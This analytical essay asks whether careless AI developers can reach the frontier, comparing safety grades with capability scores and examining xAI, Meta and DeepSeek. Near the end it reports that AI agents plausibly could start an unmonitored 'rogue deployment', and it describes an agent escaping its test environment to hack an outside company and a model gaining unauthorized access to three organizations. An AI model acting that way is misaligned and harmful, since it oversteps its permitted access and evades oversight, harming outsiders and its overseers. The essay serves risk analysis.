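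The chance of a catastrophe is lower than these figures, because a careless company might be lucky or correct its mistakes in time. Suppose that each developer that is both careless and capable has a 20 percent chance of causing one. With eight developers, the overall risk is about 22 percent if each has a 15 percent chance of being both, and about 11 percent if each has a 7.5 percent chance. In this example, weakening the careless teams does cut the risk roughly in half, which would be well worth having, but the remaining risk is still large.

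*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates the chance of a catastrophe when one country leads in AI and another follows, and shows why the follower can matter even when the leader is careful. The two countries' risks can't simply be added together, because only one country can cause the first catastrophe. The model therefore weights each country's risk at each moment by the chance that neither has caused a catastrophe yet.

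The paper examines two ways the leader could be more cautious, a ceiling on risk and a delay that limits its researchers to AI models from some months earlier. On their own, these lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent with the ceiling and 68 percent with the delay. But under one of the model's assumptions about how the race ends, if the follower keeps racing, the total risk rises from 80 percent to 97 percent with the ceiling and 87 percent with the delay. The follower's share of that total grows from 13 percentage points to 47 and 36, respectively.

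Those figures depend on the model's assumptions about how dangerous AI development is, and many readers will find them far too high. The direction of the effect is more useful than its size. If a follower has more time to cause harm, that harm can outweigh the benefit of the leader's caution.

Even well-meaning developers can create a similar problem. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take a step that affects them all. If each person relies only on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best. According to an EA Forum entry, the chance of a harmful step grows with the number of people deciding this way. Suppose eight careful developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release. If their errors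 are independent, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one releases it.

### When developers influence one another

The figure of 73 percent is based on the assumption that whether one developer is both careless and competent is unrelated to whether the others are. That is unlikely, because AI companies hire from the same pool of engineers, face many of the same laws and watch one another closely.

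If the eight developers share something that makes them all careful or all careless, the chance of at least one capable, careless developer is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case where all eight are alike, the chance would be 15 percent rather than 73 percent.

A milder version is more plausible. Suppose the industry is equally likely to be calm or racing, and each developer has a 5 percent chance of being both careless and competent in a calm industry and a 25 percent chance in a racing one. The average is still 15 percent, but the chance of at least one such developer falls from 73 to 62 percent, while the chance of three or more rises from 11 to 16 percent.

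Competition for scarce engineers could have the opposite effect. If one company hires most of the best people, its rivals are less likely to be competent. For the same average chance that a developer is both capable and careless, the number of such developers would then vary less, and there would more likely be at least one.

Companies can also push one another to cut precautions, as firms do in the race model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Even a weak company can do this by releasing untested products, because a stronger and more careful one may cut its own tests to avoid losing customers. The industry would then have one more capable, careless developer. In that case, 15 percent would be too low a starting figure, and the correlation among companies before they reacted to one another would be a poor guide to their behavior afterwards.

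The two-person AI race experiment gives this some support, since players tended to follow an opponent's unsafe choice with one of their own. But that result was exploratory, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* notes that real races last longer and involve many competitors, regulation and concern for reputation. Concern for reputation could discourage copying, because a company may win customers by being visibly more careful than a rival.

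## Are the less careful AI developers also the less capable ones?

The correlations in the examples above are invented, but outsiders have scored nine leading AI companies on both safety and capability. Those scores allow a rough estimate of the real correlation.

### How reviewers graded the companies

The safety scores come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff collected evidence about the nine companies up to June 3, 2026, mostly from company documents, test results and news reports, and sent each company a survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests whether its models can help with cyberattacks and whether employees can safely report a danger.

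The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). They graded against fixed standards but decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores.

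Anthropic scored highest at 2.66, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. No company earned more than a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

### Comparing the grades with capability

The table shows the capability score of each company's best model on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* at the end of October 2026. Artificial Analysis is an independent firm that runs the same tests on every model. Raschka (2026) reports that the version in use at the time gave equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

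| Company | Safety grade | Safety rank | Capability score | Capability rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 58 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 57 | 3 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 59 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 32 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 6 | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 35 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 32 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
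| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 26 | 9 | 0 |

A rank correlation uses only the order of the companies, so it doesn't matter that the two scales have different units. If *D* is the sum of the last column and *n* is the number of companies, the rank correlation is

1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

Here *D* is 16.5 and *n* is 9, which gives 1 − 99/720, or 0.86. If safety and capability were unrelated, fewer than 1 in 200 random orderings would match this well.

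The developers that reviewers graded as less careful were mostly the less capable ones. The correlation is surprisingly high, since leading companies should span a narrow range, which would weaken any link. One reason may be that these nine companies still vary a lot in capability, as the best model scored more than twice as high as Mistral's.

With only nine cases, the estimate is still very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to nearly 1, and even that assumes the companies are a random sample, which they aren't.

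The result was similar in some other months. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces Artificial Analysis's scores from June 7, four days after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Meta's score is missing, but the correlation across the other eight companies is 0.86. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis's *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. A few days later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place, ahead of Google, which put the top three companies in the same order as their safety grades. If the other six kept their October positions, the correlation rose to 0.91.

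The ranking was different in July. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), xAI then had the third-best model of the nine companies, and Google had no model scoring above 50, which put it behind Z.ai and Meta as well. The correlation was at most 0.78, whatever the order of the bottom four companies, so a few product launches can evidently change it a good deal.

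Much of the correlation also comes from the gap between the three best-graded companies and everyone else. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the October correlation falls to 0.70, with a range from about −0.3 to nearly 1, and the June correlation falls to 0.40. The 0.70 depends on Meta ranking first and Mistral last of the remaining six on both measures. Among the other four, the correlation is about −0.1, so the grades don't help predict which of them has the best model.

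### Careless or just quiet?

A company can get a poor grade from the Future of Life Institute because it takes few precautions or because it says little about them. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell which, since companies control what they disclose and it has to assume that their official reports are true. The five companies that answered its survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the five with the highest grades.

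If capable companies publish more, perhaps because more people ask them questions, they would get higher grades even if every company took the same precautions. However, answering a survey may itself be a sign of care.

The grades for current harms offer a partial check, because they depend more on things outsiders can observe, such as how models do on safety tests and what damage they have reportedly done. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and Alibaba a C-, Meta and DeepSeek a D-, and xAI and Mistral an F. These grades have a rank correlation of 0.71 with the October capability scores across all nine companies, but 0.06 without the top three.

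This suggests that the three leaders really do better on visible harms, but the rest of the overall pattern may be due in large part to disclosure and paperwork. Letter grades for six companies are thin evidence, though, and this domain has its own biases. For example, a company with a billion users will probably face more lawsuits than one with a million, even if its product is no more dangerous.

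Mistral objected on different grounds, telling Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download and modify their models, whose customers can add whatever controls they need. One indicator does favor closed models, because it scores companies on whether they prevent people from training the safeguards out of a model, which is very hard once people have their own copy. But the indicator also measures a real risk, since somebody who wants help with a weapon will not add controls.

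Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This could lower all the grades without changing the ranking. It would matter more if reviewers gave higher grades to companies whose products impressed them. Outsiders can't check how closely the reviewers agreed because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

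### Money, chips and the choice of companies

Money may explain part of the correlation, since a rich developer can pay for both computing power and a safety team. It can't explain all of it, because Meta got a D+ and xAI an F although both are richly funded. Many of the missing precautions are also cheap. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework of their own, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Any company that can afford to train one of these models can afford to write those documents. Money probably explains more about expensive precautions, such as long tests by outside experts.

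Capability may also make companies more careful, or at least give them more chances to show care. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, some in runs that cost less than $50. A company with a system like that has to decide who may use it, which gives it precautions to take and write about that a company with a model much weaker at finding flaws doesn't need.

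American export controls handicap Chinese companies by limiting their access to the most advanced chips. Chinese companies also work under binding national rules and publish fewer voluntary policies than American companies. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese law to make the grading fairer, but some bias may remain. These differences don't seem to explain the correlation, because it was still 0.83 in October among the six companies outside China. By mid-November, those six were probably in the same order on both measures.

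The correlation also depends on which companies the institute graded. The institute started from a popularity ranking of models in April, but also required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which may be why it included Mistral. It kept DeepSeek even though the company was no longer in the top ten. It left out Moonshot AI, a Chinese company whose Kimi K3 was the third-best model in the world in July. A later Moonshot model scored 46 in October, ahead of five of the nine graded companies. If the reviewers had graded Moonshot and put it last, the October correlation would have been 0.72 instead of 0.86.

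### What happened when grades changed

Following the same company over time removes some of the differences that muddy a comparison between companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* ranked xAI fourth with 1.17 and Meta sixth with 1.10. By summer, Meta had risen to fourth with 1.32 and xAI had fallen to seventh with 0.65. The winter ranks were nearly meaningless, because only 0.19 points separated fourth from eighth. The drop in xAI's score is harder to dismiss, although some of it may reflect a new mix of reviewers, two new indicators on incidents and military use, and xAI's first failure to answer the survey.

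Meta's capability rose along with its grade. A copy of Artificial Analysis's scores on the Chinese site lmlearning.cn lists Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick at 18, far below the best models. In July 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, and by the end of October Meta was fourth of the nine companies. Over the same period, it published a more detailed safety framework and did more testing. This fits the idea that care and capability go together, but both improvements could have come from the same increase in spending, or Meta could have done more testing because its model was better.

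xAI is a much worse fit. Stanford HAI (2026), an institute at Stanford University, lists ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. On this scale, an 8-point lead means winning about 51 percent of comparisons, so xAI was practically level with the leader. Its safety grade fell during these same months. In July, just after the evidence for that grade closed, its Grok 4.5 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index, only 6 points behind Anthropic's best model.

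By the end of October, xAI was 24 points behind the leader. This gap isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because Artificial Analysis had switched to a different set of tests, but xAI had also slipped from third to fifth among the nine. Neglect may have begun to hurt its performance, as the repair-work explanation predicts, or rivals may equally have released better models in those three months. Z.ai followed a similar path, with a smaller fall in its grade. It scored 51 in June, which Meta matched a few weeks later, and then dropped towards the bottom of the nine.

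Evidence from three companies over less than a year can't settle the question, but it does show that a company's safety grade can fall while its models are close to the best in the world.

### Other signs of care

A second measure of safety would help, but the obvious candidates share much of the index's evidence. SaferAI rates companies' published safety frameworks, and the institute borrowed SaferAI's list of indicators. AI Lab Watch tracks what companies do to prevent catastrophes, and the institute used its records of safety research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also scored Anthropic above OpenAI on governance, but it too relied on what companies had published. If all these ratings agree, it may be only because they are based on the same documents.

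The four companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. Counting broken promises would be a better test of behavior and would make these companies look worse, but a simple count would also favor companies that never made a promise they could break.

Letting outsiders inspect unreleased models is harder to fake than a policy document. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they used them, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). These four companies have the highest safety grades and were also the most capable of the nine in October. This is only modest support for the correlation, because it is unclear whether the other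 five refused or never had the chance.

Those four companies were the most willing to be inspected, but they had not ruled out one of the basic hazards of their work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents working inside them plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

### Lapses at the best-graded companies

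Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grades for existential safety, but each got only a D+. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for controlling AI more capable than people. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Several of the leaders' failings fit the definition of carelessness because they involve precautions the companies know about. One such precaution is a human uplift trial, which measures how much an AI helps people with a dangerous task by comparing those who use it with those who don't. None of the nine companies ran one on the flagship models that the institute examined. Almost none had a truly independent review of their safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time, and its leaders can overrule its safety advisers.

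The abandoned pledges to pause are harder to judge. Anthropic used to commit to pausing by itself, but now says it will consider a pause depending on what its competitors do. As Karnofsky described, a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The reviewers replied that if every company waits for the others, all of them have a reason to do less. The race model predicts the same for a close contest, and in July the three best models came from three different companies and were within three points of one another. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

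Anthropic, the company with the highest grade, publishes reports on the risks of its own models. A review by METR (May 2026) found that one of these reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, which METR thought was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about the risk. METR also warned that the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research at an earlier stage than Anthropic was considering.

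Publishing a report that critics can examine is also a sign of care. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was glad that Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts in its August report when it didn't have to, and would have expected mistakes at least as bad. Investigators found many lapses at Cruise because they searched its files, and an open company will likewise seem to have more lapses than a secretive one that behaves worse.

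The most serious incidents harmed outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes a Euronews report on two of them from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies sent documents about the incidents to the European Union's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and demanded more information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

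The legal consequences are uncertain. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). An inquiry would not prove wrongdoing, and a single escape could happen to a careful company. But any developer would know to keep an agent that can hack from leaving its test environment, and the two companies with the best safety grades both failed to do so within a few months.

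Capability made these failures worse. A weak model in an equally leaky test environment might never have found the way out, and would probably have done little damage if it had. A zoo with a two-meter fence around its tigers takes more precautions than a farmer with a one-meter fence around sheep, yet the zoo is far more dangerous. The index compares companies' precautions, but the precautions a company needs grow with its models' abilities. A correlation between grades and capability therefore doesn't show that the leading companies are safer.

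Whether any careless company has reached the frontier depends on how one defines "careless." If the definition includes dropping a pledge to pause or letting an agent escape, some of the strongest AI companies are careless. If it includes only a failing safety grade, the clearest example of a careless but capable company is xAI, which in July had a better model than Google and an F for safety.

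## How can a well-funded AI company be both careless and capable?

xAI skipped precautions and still reached the frontier, although companies that do this are expected to lose time to their own failures. It had enough money to survive failures that would have put a small company out of business. Other developers had already published much of what it needed to know. Many of the precautions it skipped would have protected people who weren't its customers, so skipping them created little repair work.

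xAI is a well-funded entrant, meaning a company that joins the frontier late and quickly by spending very large sums. Meta resembles one, because it rebuilt its AI work almost from scratch in 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, caught up by relying more on published methods and efficient engineering.

### What money can buy

Suppose a careful company has 100 units of computing power and loses 10 percent to crashed or badly planned training runs, leaving 90 useful units. A careless rival loses 40 percent, but if it starts with 200 units, it still has 120 useful ones. It would need only 150 units to match the careful company, so it has to buy 50 percent more chips to make up for its carelessness. That expense could bankrupt a start-up, but a company with a very rich owner might hardly notice it.

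After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, Meta spent heavily to improve its AI. That summer, it paid about $14 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of its AI work. It also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals, reportedly offering some of them pay packages worth more than $100 million.

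Meta began its "ground-up overhaul" fourteen months before releasing Muse Wonder Full, according to the company's *Muse Wonder* (2026). By September 2026, a month before Muse Wonder Full's results, only two Anthropic models scored higher than Meta's best on Artificial Analysis's index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Muse Wonder Full then scored 56, two points behind Anthropic's best model and three ahead of OpenAI's, according to Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

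Money alone can't explain the recovery, because Meta was already one of the richest companies in the world when it released Llama 4. The biggest changes were in who did the work and how they did it. Experienced researchers know things that people rarely write down, such as which early signs mean that a training run will fail. A company that hires them can gain, in a few months, careful habits that take years to develop.

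But those habits mostly protect the company's own training runs. A company can hire the best people at training models without hiring anyone to test whether the models are dangerous. Meta did take more precautions as its models improved. The Future of Life Institute credits it with paying outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe, but criticizes it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Meta is therefore good evidence that a company can return to the frontier in little more than a year by spending heavily, but weaker evidence that a very careless company can do so.

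### Following takes less skill than leading

The first team to build a new kind of model has to try many ideas that fail. Once it publishes what worked, later teams can use its fixes and skip most of those failures.

A company that is behind can learn from a leader by reading research papers. It can also download an open-weight model, which its maker lets anyone copy and modify, and improve that instead of starting from nothing. Or it can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

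DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model compared two ways of teaching an open-weight model from Alibaba to reason. Practicing on problems, with rewards for correct answers, brought the model to 47 percent on a difficult mathematics competition. The researchers also tried distillation, training the same model on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1's help. That version scored 73 percent and took far less computing power to train.

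OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, though its training data included web pages with text that OpenAI's models had written. Outsiders can't tell how much either kind of copying contributed to DeepSeek's models.

DeepSeek's engineers were capable. The company estimated that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, far less than people expected for a model that good. The total cost was higher, because that figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek also reported that it never had to restart the run from an earlier point, which suggests very careful work.

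DeepSeek was much less careful about risks to other people. When researchers at Cisco gave its R1 model 50 harmful requests in early 2025, it complied with all of them. The security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chats open to anyone on the internet. More than a year later, DeepSeek still hadn't published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute says that leaving the control of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

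DeepSeek is therefore a better example of a company that is careful with its own work but careless about outsiders than of a badly run company that reached the frontier by copying.

Copying also seems to have limits. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests in its index so that 60 percent of the score came from tests with secret questions or answers. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old tests and 12 points behind on the new ones, though its developer, Moonshot AI, had not yet released the weights. Followers may have tuned their models to well-known tests, or the new tests may cover harder work.

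The gap was especially wide in science. On a test of scientific research tasks, DeepSeek's best model scored 13 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. On programming tasks from real projects, DeepSeek's model scored 28 percent and the leading model scored 46 percent.

A company that trails the leader can still be dangerous. If models can help an amateur make a biological weapon once they reach a certain level of ability, a company that is a year behind will reach that level a year later. The delay gives governments and careful developers a year to prepare, which could be very valuable. But the existence of a better model elsewhere won't make the trailing company's model any safer.

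### Why the skill requirement falls

In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued that cheaper computing makes it easier to build AI without understanding how it works, because developers can use brute force and combine techniques they only partly understand. He saw no reason to think that more computing power would also make it easier to give an AI safe goals. Better hardware would therefore lower the skill needed to build a powerful AI but leave the skill needed to control it about the same.

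A developer with enough computing power could make up for some of its ignorance by running more experiments. Natural selection is an extreme example of trial and error without understanding. It produced human intelligence by acting on an enormous number of variations over a very long time.

Improvements in training methods have since made the same point stronger. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If a developer needs *C* units of computing today and the requirement halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it needs

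C × 2^(−t/h)

If the computing needed for a given model halves every eight months, a model that takes $100 million worth of computing today would take $12.5 million worth in two years. If chips also became half as expensive for the same power, the cost would be about $6 million. With chip prices unchanged, the plausible range of halving times gives a cost in two years of about $4 million to $30 million.

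Small teams may have gained much less than that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements separately and found that the largest ones helped mainly when developers used a lot of computing power. If they are right, falling costs have helped rich latecomers more than amateurs.

Funding is only a rough measure of engineering skill. A training run can become cheaper and still require people who know how to keep thousands of chips working together. But some of that knowledge has become easier to get, because developers share training software and AI coding tools can do more of the programming.

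Matching a model that was impressive a year or two ago takes less and less skill, but being among the leaders may take no less skill than before, because the leaders keep improving. If a catastrophe requires only a certain level of ability, a growing number of companies will reach that level, and the least careful of them will eventually be less competent than today's leaders.

### Neglect that doesn't lower a test score

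A company that releases a weak model learns almost at once that it is weak, because Artificial Analysis publishes scores soon after many releases and programmers can often switch to a competitor's model in a few minutes. But if the company skips its tests for dangerous capabilities, it may see no consequences for years, or until somebody gets hurt.

xAI's precautions have gaps that customers would be unlikely to notice. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. xAI had published no results on whether its models could speed up AI research, which matters because an AI that improves AI could become dangerous faster than people can respond. Nor did it have any procedure that would turn a worrying test result into a decision about releasing the model.

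The missing tests would not have cost much. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times investigation, reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $920 million a month to use about 110,000 chips, or roughly $8,400 per chip. If a safety team used 1,000 chips for two weeks, SpaceX would lose about $4 million in rent. SpaceX's AI business brings in that much in little more than an hour, based on the $7.6 billion in revenue that Ehsan (2026) reports for the third quarter of 2026 in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*.

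Elon Musk, who founded xAI and runs SpaceX, reportedly told staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU", meaning revenue per AI chip. He asked some engineers to justify their chip use every week and warned that anyone who wasted chips could lose their job. These warnings don't appear to have been about safety tests, but a test for dangerous capabilities uses chips and brings in no revenue, so an engineer would struggle to justify one by revenue per chip.

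Besides the expense of the chips, a delay can disrupt a company's release schedule. According to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), Musk planned in June 2026 to release a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. On that schedule, a six-week safety test would still be running when the next model was ready.

### xAI's rise

Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had started. The company released its first model, Grok-1, that November. In xAI's own tests, Grok-1 did better than the model used in the original ChatGPT but much worse than OpenAI's GPT-4.

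xAI then built a huge computing center very quickly. IT之家 reports that the company finished Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024. It began with about 100,000 chips, and xAI said it doubled the number in another three months.

Some of that speed came from gas turbines that polluted the surrounding area. xAI brought them in because the local grid could not supply enough electricity at first. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 turbines at the site, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15 and didn't yet have it. Local officials said that temporary turbines needed no permit in their first year, so whether xAI broke the rules was in dispute. Legal or not, the turbines gave off nitrogen oxides, the same pollutants as Volkswagen's diesels. They also helped xAI train its models sooner, so external carelessness made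 the company faster, as the race model assumes.

xAI's models rose to the top in less than two years, and their position has changed a great deal since then:

| Date | xAI's best model at the time | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Grok-1 | Well behind GPT-4 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | First on Arena |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | First on Artificial Analysis's index, 3 points ahead |
| March 2026 | A later Grok model | Second company on Arena, almost level with Anthropic |
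| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Third of the nine graded companies |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | Level with OpenAI and 2 points behind Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Not stated | Fifth of the nine companies, 24 points behind on new tests |

### Careless at the top

The clearest example of a company being both careless and capable is xAI in July 2025. The day before xAI launched Grok 4, the Grok chatbot on Musk's social network X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. xAI blamed a faulty change to the software around the model and said the change had been in use for 16 hours. A day later, Grok 4 took first place on Artificial Analysis's index.

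xAI launched Grok 4 without the usual report on its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly for this, and xAI published a short report in August. It had also missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework, which it released at about the same time as the report. These were precautions that xAI clearly knew of, because it had promised one of them itself.

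Fear of falling behind doesn't fully explain this neglect, because xAI had just taken the lead, though it may have expected that lead to be brief. If a company skips a safety report while it has the best model in the world, being ahead is unlikely to make it careful.

A more harmful failure followed in late December 2025 and early January 2026, when users of X used Grok to edit photographs of real people to make them appear nearly naked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and X restricted the feature in mid-January.

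This case fits the idea that companies respond to harm more readily than to risk. Other developers block such requests, so xAI could easily have known of the precaution. It acted within weeks once victims were visible and governments threatened penalties. Nobody had similar evidence of harm from the missing tests for dangerous capabilities, and the company still got a failing grade six months later. The scandal didn't visibly weaken xAI's engineering, since its model was close to the top of Arena in March.

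SpaceX, whose record on worker injuries was already poor, bought xAI in February 2026. The purchase gave xAI a parent company that could support it even if few people paid for Grok. A smaller AI company would have had to satisfy its customers or find new investors.

### Why xAI fell back

xAI's position weakened in early 2026 in ways that Arena did not show. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), which uses the division's name at the time, put Grok 4.6 at 61, 23 points above the earlier Grok 4.3. The company had therefore dropped well behind before it recovered that summer.

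Staff departures may have contributed. By mid-February 2026, six of xAI's twelve founders had left. In March, Musk said that xAI had not been built properly the first time and was being rebuilt. If he meant its technical work as well as its organization, the rebuilding is repair work on a large scale. Hurried early decisions may have helped xAI reach the top in 2025 and then slowed it in 2026.

Money also helped with the recovery. IANS reports that xAI gave Grok 4.5 additional training on data from Cursor, the AI code editor, and that the model behind it was about three times the size of the one then running Grok on X. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August. On the same day, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) describes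 the purchase as a way to catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic.

Musk's gloom is a little surprising, because he was speaking within days of Grok 4.6's strong result. He may have cared more about sales than test scores, or he may have known that rivals had better models on the way. By November, he was telling SpaceX staff that the company was behind.

The change of tests probably accounts for only part of the growth in xAI's gap behind the leader, from 2 points in August to 24 in October. The new tests widened the gap for the best open-weight model by 9 points. If they had the same effect on Grok, they would explain less than half of its 22-point increase. Rivals also released better models in the meantime, and the new tests may have been especially hard for Grok.

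On this evidence, xAI has been both careless and capable, but it hasn't stayed at the top for long. It led in February and July of 2025 and was close behind the leaders in March, July and August of 2026. It lost ground between those peaks and ended October well behind. Its record fits neither the claim that careless companies can't reach the frontier nor the claim that carelessness does them no harm.

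A developer that reaches the frontier repeatedly but briefly could still cause a catastrophe, because it needs to build a dangerous system only once. Even when xAI was behind the frontier, the models it produced were better than anything available to anyone a year or two earlier.

### What holds careless companies back

Large training runs go badly when the engineering is sloppy. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, most of them caused by faulty hardware. Its engineers had prepared well enough that the chips still did useful work more than 90 percent of the time. A team without automatic checks and frequent backups would have lost much more time, and at some point extra money can't make up for that.

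This pressure affects almost only internal carelessness, because a training run that produces a model with dangerous abilities looks like a success. DeepSeek shows that a company can have much more of one kind of care than the other.

External carelessness could also weaken a company's engineering by driving staff away, if researchers who worry about safety are also good engineers and prefer careful employers. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. But people leave companies for many reasons, such as burnout, disagreements and better offers, and most of xAI's founders didn't cite safety. Departures can also make a careless company more careless, because fewer of the remaining staff will object to risky decisions. A rich company can then buy replacements, as SpaceX did with Cursor.

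Business customers want models that don't make things up or break their software, and developers respond to this demand. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Muse Ember declined to answer 64 percent of the questions in a test of factual knowledge. As a result, when it didn't know the answer, it guessed wrongly half as often as a similar Anthropic model. A bank would value that caution because a wrong answer could cost it money.

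The same bank has little reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Customers would press a company to fix external carelessness only if they feared legal liability or damage to their own reputations, or if they demanded safety tests before signing a contract. Grok's scandals may have deterred some customers, but Musk doesn't seem to have mentioned this when he explained why xAI was behind.

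The strongest pressure on xAI in 2026 came from the market for computing power. Since May, SpaceX has rented chips to other AI developers. These rentals now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. In August, Musk briefly renamed a group chat of engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". SpaceX also discussed renting computing power to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

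This market moves chips from weaker developers to stronger ones. A company whose models sell well can earn more from each chip, so it can pay more in rent than a weaker rival could earn by keeping it. In this case, the chips went from a company with a failing safety grade to the two with the best and third-best grades.

But the market rewards revenue rather than care, so a careless company with the most profitable model could rent chips from careful ones in the same way. The rent also gives SpaceX more money for another attempt. In November, it announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centers in Arizona and Texas. Its agreements with Anthropic run to 2029, but after early 2027 either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If the agreements were canceled, SpaceX could use those chips to train Grok.
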